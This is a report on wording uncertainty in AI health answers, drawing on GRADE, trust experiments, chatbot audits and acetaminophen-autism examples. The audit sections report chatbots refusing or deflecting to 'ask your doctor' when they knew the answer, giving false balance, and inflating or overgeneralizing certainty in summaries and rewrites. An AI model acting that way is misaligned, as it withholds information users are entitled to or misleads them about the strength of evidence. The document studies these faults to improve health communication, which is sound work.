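A sentence that gives an effect without the certainty of the evidence can mislead. Santesso and colleagues describe a review in which waiving fees for cataract surgery almost doubled the number of people who had it, with a risk ratio of 1.94. The certainty of the evidence was low, so "waiving fees increases uptake" would present a doubtful result as a fact.

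Writers choose the verb phrase from the best estimate and ignore the width of the confidence interval, because the certainty rating already reflects it. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and patients would consider one point important. If the certainty is low, writers should say "the treatment may increase quality of life". It would be wrong to write "no effect" because the interval includes zero. If the estimate were 0.3, the correct wording would be "may have little to no effect".

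To test the wordings, Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, most of them specialists in reviews or guidelines. Just over half rejected "likely" for low-certainty evidence. The plan had been to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable, but "suggests" stayed in the template even though 57% rejected it. Some respondents objected that "may" could also mean "may not". The survey shows which wordings specialists will accept, but not how patients understand them.

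Survey respondents thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain", so the template now has "the evidence is uncertain". This change is especially useful for assistants, because when one writes "I'm not sure whether this drug causes headaches", the user can't tell whether the studies are weak or the assistant has forgotten them. "The studies don't settle whether this drug causes headaches" has only the first meaning.

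For the acetaminophen ratings given earlier, the template produces "ordinary use in pregnancy probably results in little to no difference in autism" and, for use lasting a month or more, "the evidence is very uncertain". In the first statement, "little to no difference" covers anything up to 25 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. A parent may not consider that trivial, so an assistant should give that figure too.

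### How people read "rare", "likely" and "probable"

Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret words for probability. On average, people took "possible" to mean a 43% chance, "probable" 70%, "likely" 72% and "very likely" 84%. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 100% for "probable" and from 0% to 80% for "rare". According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that each person uses a word fairly consistently but that different people use it differently. For example, one reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

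Official definitions don't help readers who don't know them. On European drug labels, "rare" means that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 users get the side effect, but the average reader takes it to mean about 1 in 10. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, but readers put it at about 59%. An assistant that copies these words from a leaflet will make most side effects sound far more frequent than they are.

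The averages for "probable" and "likely" are so close that an assistant can use either for moderate certainty. But most of the studies asked about the chance of a side effect or a disease, while GRADE's "probably" describes how certain the evidence is. "This drug probably raises the risk of stroke" could therefore alarm someone who takes it to mean they will probably have a stroke. Adding "by about 1 in 1,000 over ten years" makes that misreading much less likely.

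Patients also tend to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, a majority preferred them, either alone or with words.

### "May cause" and "is associated with"

Scientists write "is associated with" to avoid claiming causation, but readers often infer it anyway. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes experiments by Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University. In the first, 71 people rated out of 100 how strongly headlines implied causation. Headlines stating that breastfeeding "makes" children behave better scored 75 or more. "Is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored about 50, regardless of the reader's science education.

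In further experiments, readers took "can make" as a fairly strong causal claim. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them about the same as a plain association, or lower. Yet "may cause" raises the possibility of causation, while "is associated with" only reports a pattern. A user who reads either phrase will probably get the same vague impression that the claim has some truth to it.

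Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, used invented names so that readers couldn't rely on background knowledge. When people read that one thing was associated with a higher risk of another and had to choose which was the cause, about 85% chose the first. In a later study, participants could also answer that a third factor explained the association, but most still chose a causal reading. Fewer people inferred a cause when the wording was "is associated with" and didn't mention risk or probability, but 47% still did.

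The effect may be strongest for medicines. In *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, Lassiter and Franke (2024) told some participants that one of the two items was a drug, and 88% to 89% of them chose it as the cause. They had no "neither" option, which probably inflated the figure. Lassiter and Franke argue that the inference can be reasonable, because listeners assume that a speaker is answering a question they care about. If so, a user who asks an assistant "does this drug cause asthma?" and gets the reply "it is associated with a higher risk of asthma" has good reason to take that as a yes.

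A better reply states the other explanation: "Children whose mothers took the drug had more asthma, but the mothers' own asthma could be the reason." This leaves the reader less to infer, though these experiments did not test a sentence like it.

### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that how much trust is lost depends on the wording. The research included four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

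In the first experiment, participants read about one of three topics. For unemployment, they read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the vague warning. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number.

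On the BBC website, giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust. Adding only "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect either, but that was because readers did not notice any uncertainty, so those words are too weak to serve as hedges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also found that vague warnings lowered trust in the information more than ranges did. The range showed that the unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, whereas a vague warning left readers to imagine the error. The paper recommends against replacing a known range with a general statement.

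However, readers need help interpreting a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range's width, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. An assistant can explain what the two ends would mean for the user, such as "anything from a useful benefit to a slight harm".

For causal claims, a range can also be too reassuring, because it doesn't account for confounding or poor records. For example, the Swedish whole-cohort result for acetaminophen has a narrow interval, but family background could explain the whole association. An assistant that gave only this range might keep the user's trust without deserving it, so it also needs to convey the quality of the evidence.

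### Labelling the quality of the evidence

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested such labels on 2,140 US adults in two experiments. Participants saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on covid-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the second experiment, the graphic described the quality of the evidence as high or low, or didn't mention it.

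| Label | Trust in the information (1 to 7) | Perceived effectiveness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The first two rows do not differ significantly, so people who saw no label responded much as if the evidence were strong. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may assume a clearly presented figure has good evidence behind it, or may start out neutral and react more strongly to bad news than to good. In both cases, an assistant that omits a low rating leaves the user more confident than if it had included the rating.

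The label also changed how effective people thought eye protection was, although the percentages were the same. Some readers may have confused weak evidence with a weak effect. Others may have sensibly discounted the estimate because poor studies often exaggerate benefits. The first experiment found no difference in trust between the wordings "quality of evidence" and "certainty of evidence", though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

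Giving a reason for a low rating doesn't seem to restore trust. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), 6,489 people in the UK read an estimate of how many people with covid-19 would die. Those told that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted the estimate less and were less inclined to use it in decisions. Also telling them that experts disagreed or that data were lacking didn't change the effect.

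People should trust a figure less when the evidence for it is weak. Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust in the communicator later. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) is an interview with Charlotte Dries, whose team told 800 people that a fictional vaccine had no apparent link to heart inflammation. Participants later learned that this was wrong. The health authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty from the start, and explaining the uncertainty did no harm. The participants were mostly young and educated, and Dries describes the set-up as very artificial. Still, disputed health claims are the most likely to change, and users will remember what an assistant told them.

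### When the answer comes from an AI

An AI model's wording also affects how confident people are in its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people three now-obsolete models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

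When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, they greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them spot wrong answers. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

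Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. People who are warned to doubt an answer also need to know what to do instead, such as which question to take to a pharmacist.

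An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found similar overconfidence. People checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Even when they reached the wrong verdict, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

All these questions had known answers, so the uncertainty was about the model's recall, not the evidence. The finding about length is still a reason for care, because five paragraphs on weak evidence could make it seem stronger than two sentences would, even if every paragraph is accurate.

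### Choosing the words and numbers

An assistant should use numbers for what the studies counted and words for how certain the evidence is. "12 more cases per 1,000" is clearer than "a modest increase", but converting "low certainty" into "30% likely" would imply a precision that GRADE ratings don't have. If a user asks how likely it is that an effect is real, the assistant can give a probability as long as it says the figure is its own judgement.

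An assistant should give absolute risks alongside relative ones, because relative risk alone can't determine which verb phrase to use. In an example from Santesso and colleagues, a 16% reduction in hip fractures is a small effect if it prevents 3 fractures per 1,000 people a year, and a moderate to large one if it prevents 32.

An assistant should put a single hedge on the part that is in doubt, because readers can't tell a firm finding from a guess when the whole answer is hedged. In the GRADE survey, 45% to 50% of respondents rejected sentences that piled up qualifiers such as "possible", "small" and "unimportant", and some found them confusing.

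An assistant should say why the evidence is uncertain when it says how uncertain it is, in a clause if possible. The user then knows what kind of new study would be worth hearing about, though the explanation may not restore trust.

### Three repaired sentences

The claims below are invented. Several large trials tested the sleeping tablet, the trials of the supplement lost many participants, and the evidence on the food dye comes from cohort studies.

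| Certainty | Badly worded | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Some studies suggest that the tablet may possibly be linked to falls." | "This tablet increases serious falls. Over a year, about 42 in 1,000 people who take it have one, compared with 30 in 1,000 who don't." |
| Moderate | "The supplement cuts the risk of gallstones by 20%, though there is some uncertainty." | "The supplement probably lowers the risk of gallstones slightly, from 50 to 40 in 1,000 people over five years. The main doubt is that many people dropped out of the trials." |
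| Low | "Children who eat the dye have a 20% higher risk of eczema." | "The dye may raise the risk of eczema slightly, but other differences between families could explain the result. About 120 in 1,000 children who often ate it had eczema, compared with 100 in 1,000 who rarely did." |

The first sentence uses five hedges to describe a well-established harm, so a reader would probably treat it like the weakest claims they have heard. The corrected version needs no hedges. In the second sentence, "some uncertainty" is the kind of vague warning that lowered trust most in the experiments, and readers can't tell from "20%" that the benefit is 10 people in 1,000.

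The sentence about the dye is true, but most readers would conclude from it that the dye causes eczema. In the repaired version, "may" applies only to the causal claim. The counts have no hedge because the studies observed them.

When certainty is very low but the possible harm is serious, the wording should usually still include the direction of the possible effect. In the earlier example of the glue solvent, an assistant could write, "Handling this solvent may increase the risk of miscarriage, but the evidence is very uncertain because the only study followed 80 women." A pregnant worker who read only that the evidence was very uncertain might take it as reassurance.

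## Verdicts, hedged answers and two-sided answers

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate, because readers also draw conclusions from what comes first and how much space each point gets. An answer that opens with "scientists disagree" leaves a different impression from one that opens with "probably not", even if both describe the same studies. Most answers to disputed health questions take one of four forms: a verdict, a hedged summary, an account of both sides, or a referral to a doctor or an official source.

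### Four forms of answer

A verdict opens with a direct conclusion. This suits yes-or-no questions such as "does it cause autism?", and someone holding a packet of tablets may read only the first line. A short answer also avoids the false confidence that longer explanations produced in the experiments described earlier. But a bare "no" doesn't show whether it rests on twenty trials or one good cohort study. If a later study finds a small effect, the user will conclude that the assistant was wrong rather than that the evidence has changed.

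In a hedged summary, an assistant reports only that some research suggests a link and that the findings are mixed. This is close to the honest position when the certainty of the evidence is very low. But nobody can prove such an answer wrong, so a model can safely write it about any subject. Users who see the same hedges on strong and weak evidence can't use them to tell the two apart.

Presenting both sides works best when people disagree about values. Much of the dispute over red meat was about whether a small, uncertain risk matters more to an individual or to a government, and readers need both arguments to choose between them. When the dispute is about facts, presenting two sides can suggest that they are equally well supported.

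A referral sends the user to someone with more information or responsibility. A doctor knows which other medicines a patient takes, and a regulator is responsible for the dose printed on the packet. For a woman who has needed painkillers every day for weeks, "see your doctor" may be the most useful sentence in the answer. But she still won't know whether the drug causes autism, and her doctor may not have read the sibling studies.

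### False balance and closing a question too early

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. "Some studies link acetaminophen to autism and others don't" is true but omits that the link mostly disappears when researchers compare siblings.

Two-sided answers are riskiest when many people are undecided. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reports that 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% called it definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". A two-sided answer would reinforce these people's doubt, although large studies in several countries have found no link. In the same poll, parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines as parents who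 rejected the claims.

The opposite error is to treat an open question as settled. Psychiatric News' *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (2026), an article on a survey of 30,288 US adults, describes the beliefs that vaccines and acetaminophen cause autism as "debunked". The concern is reasonable, since pregnant women who believe the acetaminophen claim may leave pain or fever untreated. But the evidence on the two claims is not equally strong. The sibling studies are good enough to reject a large effect of ordinary acetaminophen use, but the evidence on use for a month or more has very low certainty. An assistant that repeated "debunked" to a pregnant woman who takes the drug daily for migraine would wrongly imply that researchers have settled the question of prolonged use, which they have hardly studied.

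One way to tell whether a question is still open is to ask whether a plausible flaw in the best studies could reverse their answer. Poor records could cause studies to miss a small effect of acetaminophen, but not plausibly a doubling of risk. Whether the drug has any effect is therefore still open, but whether it doubles the risk is settled. The number of scientists on each side is a worse guide, because many critics may repeat a minor objection while only a few notice a serious flaw.

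### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and to give each perspective attention in proportion to its support. They should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences. On medical questions, OpenAI wants them to provide useful information and keep disclaimers brief, so only telling the user to see a doctor would not be enough.

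The first edition of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes sense for questions such as the capital of Peru, but it is harder to apply to prolonged acetaminophen use, because neither "yes" nor "no" is a confident right answer. An assistant can state with confidence that the studies don't settle the matter.

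In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and to avoid deliberate vagueness. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance and counts a willingness to disagree with experts as part of seeking the truth.

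The two companies have similar aims, and both leave the model to judge how clear the evidence is. That is difficult for a question like the one about Tylenol, where the evidence is fairly clear for ordinary use but ambiguous for prolonged use. A model could apply the advice on clear evidence to the whole question and overlook prolonged use, or apply the advice on ambiguous evidence and treat the evidence on ordinary use as evenly balanced.

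### What audits have found

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for an audit published in *BMJ Open*. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to HealthDay (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson towards an ineffective treatment or harm.

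BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the raters looked especially for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They also scored accuracy and completeness, so the 49.6% combines several faults. The chatbots wrote confidently, added few caveats and refused only two questions. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A request to list alternative treatments, for example, encourages a chatbot to name some even if none of them work.

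The researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that developers had already updated many of them.

In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. Each prompt described a simulated user and asked whether that person should have a particular screening test, medicine or counselling session. In 2025, the best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the Task Force's recommendations on 66.9% of questions. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 matched them on 87.8% and GPT-5.5 on 81.3%.

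Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute the remaining disagreements mainly to the models avoiding definite statements. In a separate classification, 98% of the answers in 2025 and 84.7% in 2026 equivocated or sent the user elsewhere for information. For example, when a pregnant woman asked about breastfeeding counselling, which the Task Force recommends with a B grade, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed its possible benefits, then called the decision personal and told her to discuss it with her healthcare provider. By contrast, when a pregnant woman asked about syphilis screening, Claude Opus 4.8 began with "Yes", cited the Task Force's A grade and mentioned her obstetric provider only for the details.

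These equivocation rates need careful interpretation. The prompts told the models twice that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice", and without that wording the 2026 rate fell to 50.8%. The classification also put "ask your doctor" in the same category as giving conflicting views. An older model, GPT-4.1 mini, did all the rating. Its ratings agreed closely across two runs, but that doesn't show they were accurate.

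The breakdown by grade is more informative for disputed claims. On questions with an I grade, for insufficient evidence, the 2026 models matched the Task Force only 40.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for A grades. Based on the match rates for each grade, I grades accounted for about three quarters of the 2026 mismatches. A cautious answer can easily fail on these questions. For example, "It depends on your circumstances, so ask your doctor" implies that the doctor will know. An assistant that instead says "Researchers don't have enough evidence to say whether this test helps" is making a definite statement and giving the user information that a referral would not.

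The models could often give the Task Force's position. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a letter grade instead of advice, GPT-5.5 gave the official grade 94.4% of the time. This probably reflects recall more than judgement, because the grades are public and widely quoted, but it means that the model's advice left out some information the model could have given.

The two audits used different models, questions and scoring, so they don't show that chatbots went from overconfident to evasive within a year. They do show that an audit that penalises only one of these faults could reward the other. A model that answered every question with a referral would seldom mislead anyone into a harmful treatment, but would be useless to a woman asking about syphilis screening.

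In a small study presented at the May 2026 meeting of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), Erick Holder and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 questions a pregnant patient might ask about acetaminophen (Tylenol), including whether it is linked to autism. They compared the answers with guidance from ACOG and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine. Contemporary OB/GYN's *How does AI handle questions about acetaminophen use in pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the answers were medically accurate and clearer than the researchers had expected. ChatGPT gave 3,000 mg as the maximum daily dose, advised the lowest effective dose for the shortest time and directed the patient to both societies.

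This is encouraging about the practical advice, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT conveyed the research well. A model can match both societies' advice on when to take the drug and still overstate how much researchers know about autism, a point on which the societies' own 2025 statements differed. The report on the study also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the match was.

### When agencies and studies disagree

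On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". In effect, it treats a referral to official sources as a complete answer. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, tested it with 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) points out that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", but a chatbot confined to official sources can only be as well informed as those sources.

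A chatbot that draws on official documents can still correct officials. President Trump claimed in August that the United States was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the America.gov chatbot contradicted this, explaining that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also used official price data to contradict the president on groceries. By that afternoon it refused to answer the grocery question, but by the evening it was answering such questions again. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that it answered some users and refused others when asked about the 2020 election and the January 6 riot. An unexplained refusal would be especially unhelpful on a health question, because the user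 couldn't tell whether the evidence was missing or the topic was off limits.

Official sources can also contradict one another. In November 2025 the CDC changed a web page to include a false claim about autism and vaccines. According to CBS News' *CDC website changes to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, several CDC officials said that political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff, and other health agencies' pages on the subject initially stayed the same. A chatbot limited to government pages could have given opposite answers that day, depending on which page it retrieved, and cited an official source for each. Citing an official source may also help an error spread, as KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) mentions research in which attributing false claims to authoritative sources made people more willing to share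 them.

Officials and researchers have continued to disagree about acetaminophen too. Yandell, McDonald and colleagues found in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (August 2026) that Kennedy had made false or misleading claims about what the science shows on the drug's use in pregnancy.

An assistant can start by separating an agency's actions from its factual claims. The FDA is the authority on what a drug label says, but its statement on whether the drug causes autism is only as credible as the evidence behind it. This distinction resolves some apparent conflicts. A regulator can reasonably warn about a possible harm before it has proof, as the FDA proposed to do for acetaminophen, so the warning alone is no reason for an assistant to raise its estimate of the risk.

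If a real conflict remains, these questions help to resolve it:

- Does the agency cite a new study or analysis, or has only its wording changed?
- Did scientific staff or independent advisers review the change?
- Have regulators in other countries reached the same conclusion from the same studies?
- Does the disagreement concern the evidence, or how cautious people should be?

The argument against letting assistants overrule agencies is strong. Models tend to overreact to single results and accept false causal claims, and a published meta-analysis can contain an error as large as the 18% figure for acetaminophen. An assistant that preferred the newest paper to the official advice would often be wrong. Assistants should therefore depart from an agency's account of the evidence only when several large studies or independent expert bodies support doing so, and they should tell the user when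 they do. The user needs to know the official position anyway, since a pharmacist or midwife may repeat it.

### Three answers about acetaminophen

Suppose a pregnant woman asks, "Does taking Tylenol in pregnancy cause autism?" An assistant could give her this verdict:

> Taking Tylenol during pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. A Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million children compared siblings and found no more autism in those whose mothers had taken the drug while pregnant with them. Tylenol is still the usual first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy.

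A hedged answer might read:

> Some studies suggest that acetaminophen use in pregnancy may be associated with a slightly higher risk of autism, but findings are mixed and no causal link has been established. Genetics and the illness being treated could also play a role. More research is needed. Talk to your doctor before taking any medicine while pregnant.

And a two-sided one:

> Scientists disagree. A 2025 review of 46 studies found that most reported a link between the drug and autism, ADHD or other developmental problems, and it recommended limiting use. Critics say the review did not properly account for family background. A large Swedish study found no link when it compared siblings, but critics say its records missed many women who took the drug.

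Every factual statement in these answers is defensible, but a reader would take quite different messages from them.

| | Verdict | Hedged | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion on ordinary use | Probably no effect | None | None |
| Certainty | "Probably", with no limit on the size of an effect | Vague doubt | Seems evenly divided |
| Main reason | The sibling comparison | None | Given, but as one side's argument |
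| Evidence against | Omitted | Mentioned without detail | Explained |
| Prolonged use | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| What to do now | Clear | Ask a doctor | Limit use, or nothing in particular |

The hedged answer can't convey how strong the evidence is, because it stays the same whatever researchers find. It would have been just as accurate in 2021, before the large sibling studies, and it would fit dozens of other drugs and conditions if the names were changed. It may also leave the user believing the claim, because many readers take "associated with" to mean "causes".

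The two-sided answer contains the most information, but its numbers are misleading. It seems to set 46 studies against one, but only 8 of the 46 concerned autism, and the Swedish study was far larger than the others. It also gives one criticism of each side, which makes the criticisms look equally serious, although missing records could hide only a small effect.

For ordinary use, the verdict comes closest to the evidence. It would serve a woman with a fever well, but it could wrongly reassure someone who takes the drug every day.

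### A combined answer

An assistant can keep the direct opening and add what the verdict lacks. The version below gives a conclusion, how certain it is, the main reason for it, the strongest evidence against it and the kind of finding that would change the conclusion. Practical advice follows in a separate paragraph.

> Taking acetaminophen now and then during pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. The evidence is fairly good, though it can't rule out a small effect. About 133 in 10,000 children are diagnosed with autism anyway, and ordinary use probably adds fewer than 25, possibly none. The main reason for this answer is that large studies in Sweden and Hong Kong found no difference between siblings whose mother took the drug in only one of the pregnancies. But studies that compare different families often find slightly more autism after use in pregnancy, and the Swedish records missed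 many women who took it. There is too little good evidence about daily use for a month or more. I would change this answer if a sibling study with accurate records of what each woman took found more autism in the exposed children. If you have a fever or pain now, acetaminophen is still the usual first choice in pregnancy. It's best to take the lowest dose that works, for as short a time as you need it, and to call your doctor or midwife if the fever is high or doesn't settle, or if you need the drug most days.

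The advice is a separate matter because it depends on more than the evidence about autism. Untreated fever has risks, and some alternatives to acetaminophen are worse. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine calls acetaminophen the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*. Someone who thought a small effect was more likely could still give the same advice.

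The main drawback of the combined answer is its length, about four times that of the verdict. A woman with a fever may not want to read about Swedish records, so an assistant could give her the first two sentences and the practical paragraph, then offer the rest. It should keep the sentence about daily use unless it already knows how often she takes the drug, because that sentence could change what she does.

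Some questions need fewer parts. If a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, "yes" and an offer of help with quitting may be enough. There is no serious contrary evidence, and an assistant that searched for some to complete the template would create false balance. The answer about acetaminophen could also create false balance, though to a lesser degree, so it gives the contrary evidence one sentence and doesn't present it as an equal side.

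When certainty is very low, "probably not" overstates the evidence. For a woman who has taken acetaminophen daily for two months, a better opening is "Researchers don't know yet, because few studies have followed women who took it for that long." The assistant can add that the Hong Kong study found no association with higher cumulative doses but counted prescriptions, not the tablets women took. The most important part of the answer is then the practical advice to see her doctor about the pain as well as the drug.

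The separate paragraph also prevents a mistake about hormone therapy. A 52-year-old with severe hot flashes may ask whether hormones will protect her heart. The evidence for women near menopause is too weak for the assistant to promise that. If the assistant said only that, she might conclude that she shouldn't take hormones, although relief from hot flashes is a good reason to consider them whether or not they help her heart.

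The mother of an autistic six-year-old needs different wording again, because advice about fever is no use to her. Even with a true risk ratio of 1.16, the highest compatible with the sibling data under the earlier assumptions, only about 14% of autism diagnoses among exposed children would be extra ones (0.16 divided by 1.16). An assistant can tell her that the tablets she took are probably not the reason her child is autistic, and that no test can settle the question for an individual child.

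## How assistants' wording drifts from the evidence

An assistant can overstate or understate the evidence even when a panel has rated it carefully. In the earlier food dye example, the researchers might write that the dye "was associated with" eczema. A summary might turn this into "the dye raises the risk of eczema", and an assistant might then tell a worried parent to cut out the dye. Each version sounds stronger than the one before, although the evidence has not changed.

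Researchers have measured several of these changes separately. Most make claims sound stronger, but some make claims sound weaker, so telling assistants to always hedge more would improve some answers and make others worse.

### Strong claims in the source papers

Some strong claims come from the studies an assistant reads. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) used a language model trained for the task to classify the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies. The model classified 31.0% of them as making a causal claim, such as that an exposure increases or leads to an outcome. Wang and Yu treated "may cause" as a report of an association, and counting it as causal would raise the share. They also excluded papers that claimed neither causation nor association. Including those papers would lower the 31.0% to about 24%.

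Wang and Yu did not check how strong the evidence was, so some of these claims may be justified. But experienced authors and larger teams made causal claims less often, even after Wang and Yu allowed for topic, study design and journal. The wording therefore seems to depend partly on who writes the paper, so an assistant that copies a paper's verbs also picks up its authors' habits.

Abstracts add to the problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so an assistant that can't open the full paper will often see only the stronger version. It may also accept that version too readily, since *Generics in science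 communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did.

An assistant can avoid much of this by describing what the researchers observed instead of repeating their verb. Software can also check for overstatement. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates systematic reviews, scans its own drafts for 12 patterns, including recommendations that don't mention the quality of the evidence and causal verbs applied to observational findings. One of its example sentences to flag says that smoking caused increased mortality in a cohort study. That claim is true and extremely well supported, so a check based only on study design would weaken some claims that should be strong. *RIGOURATE* (2026) compares each claim with the evidence in the same paper and scores how far the wording goes beyond it. This is a better test, though it can't detect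 when a claim fits the weak study it comes from but conflicts with several better ones.

### Broader claims in summaries

Summaries often apply a finding to more people than the study did. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who a finding applies to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

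Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number rose to 46 in DeepSeek's summaries, 65 in ChatGPT-4o's and 89 in Llama 3.3's. Claude models stayed closer to the originals, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained one, twice as many as the abstracts. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by experts for a medical newsletter (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). Those experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

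When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. The number of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently, but a general request for accuracy doesn't specify which details to keep.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense. This is sensible for a single study, because "the drug lowered blood sugar in the trial" doesn't imply that it will do so for the reader. But someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know what it is likely to do now. GRADE's standard wording, such as "the drug probably reduces headaches", is a general present-tense statement and would count as a broad conclusion in their study. An assistant can therefore use the past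 tense for individual studies, and the present tense with a suitable qualifier for the evidence as a whole.

### Certainty inflation in rewriting

A model can inflate certainty even when it only has to reword a single sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an abnormality on a chest X-ray. The model Qwen3 rewrote the sentence to say that lung disease was the cause.

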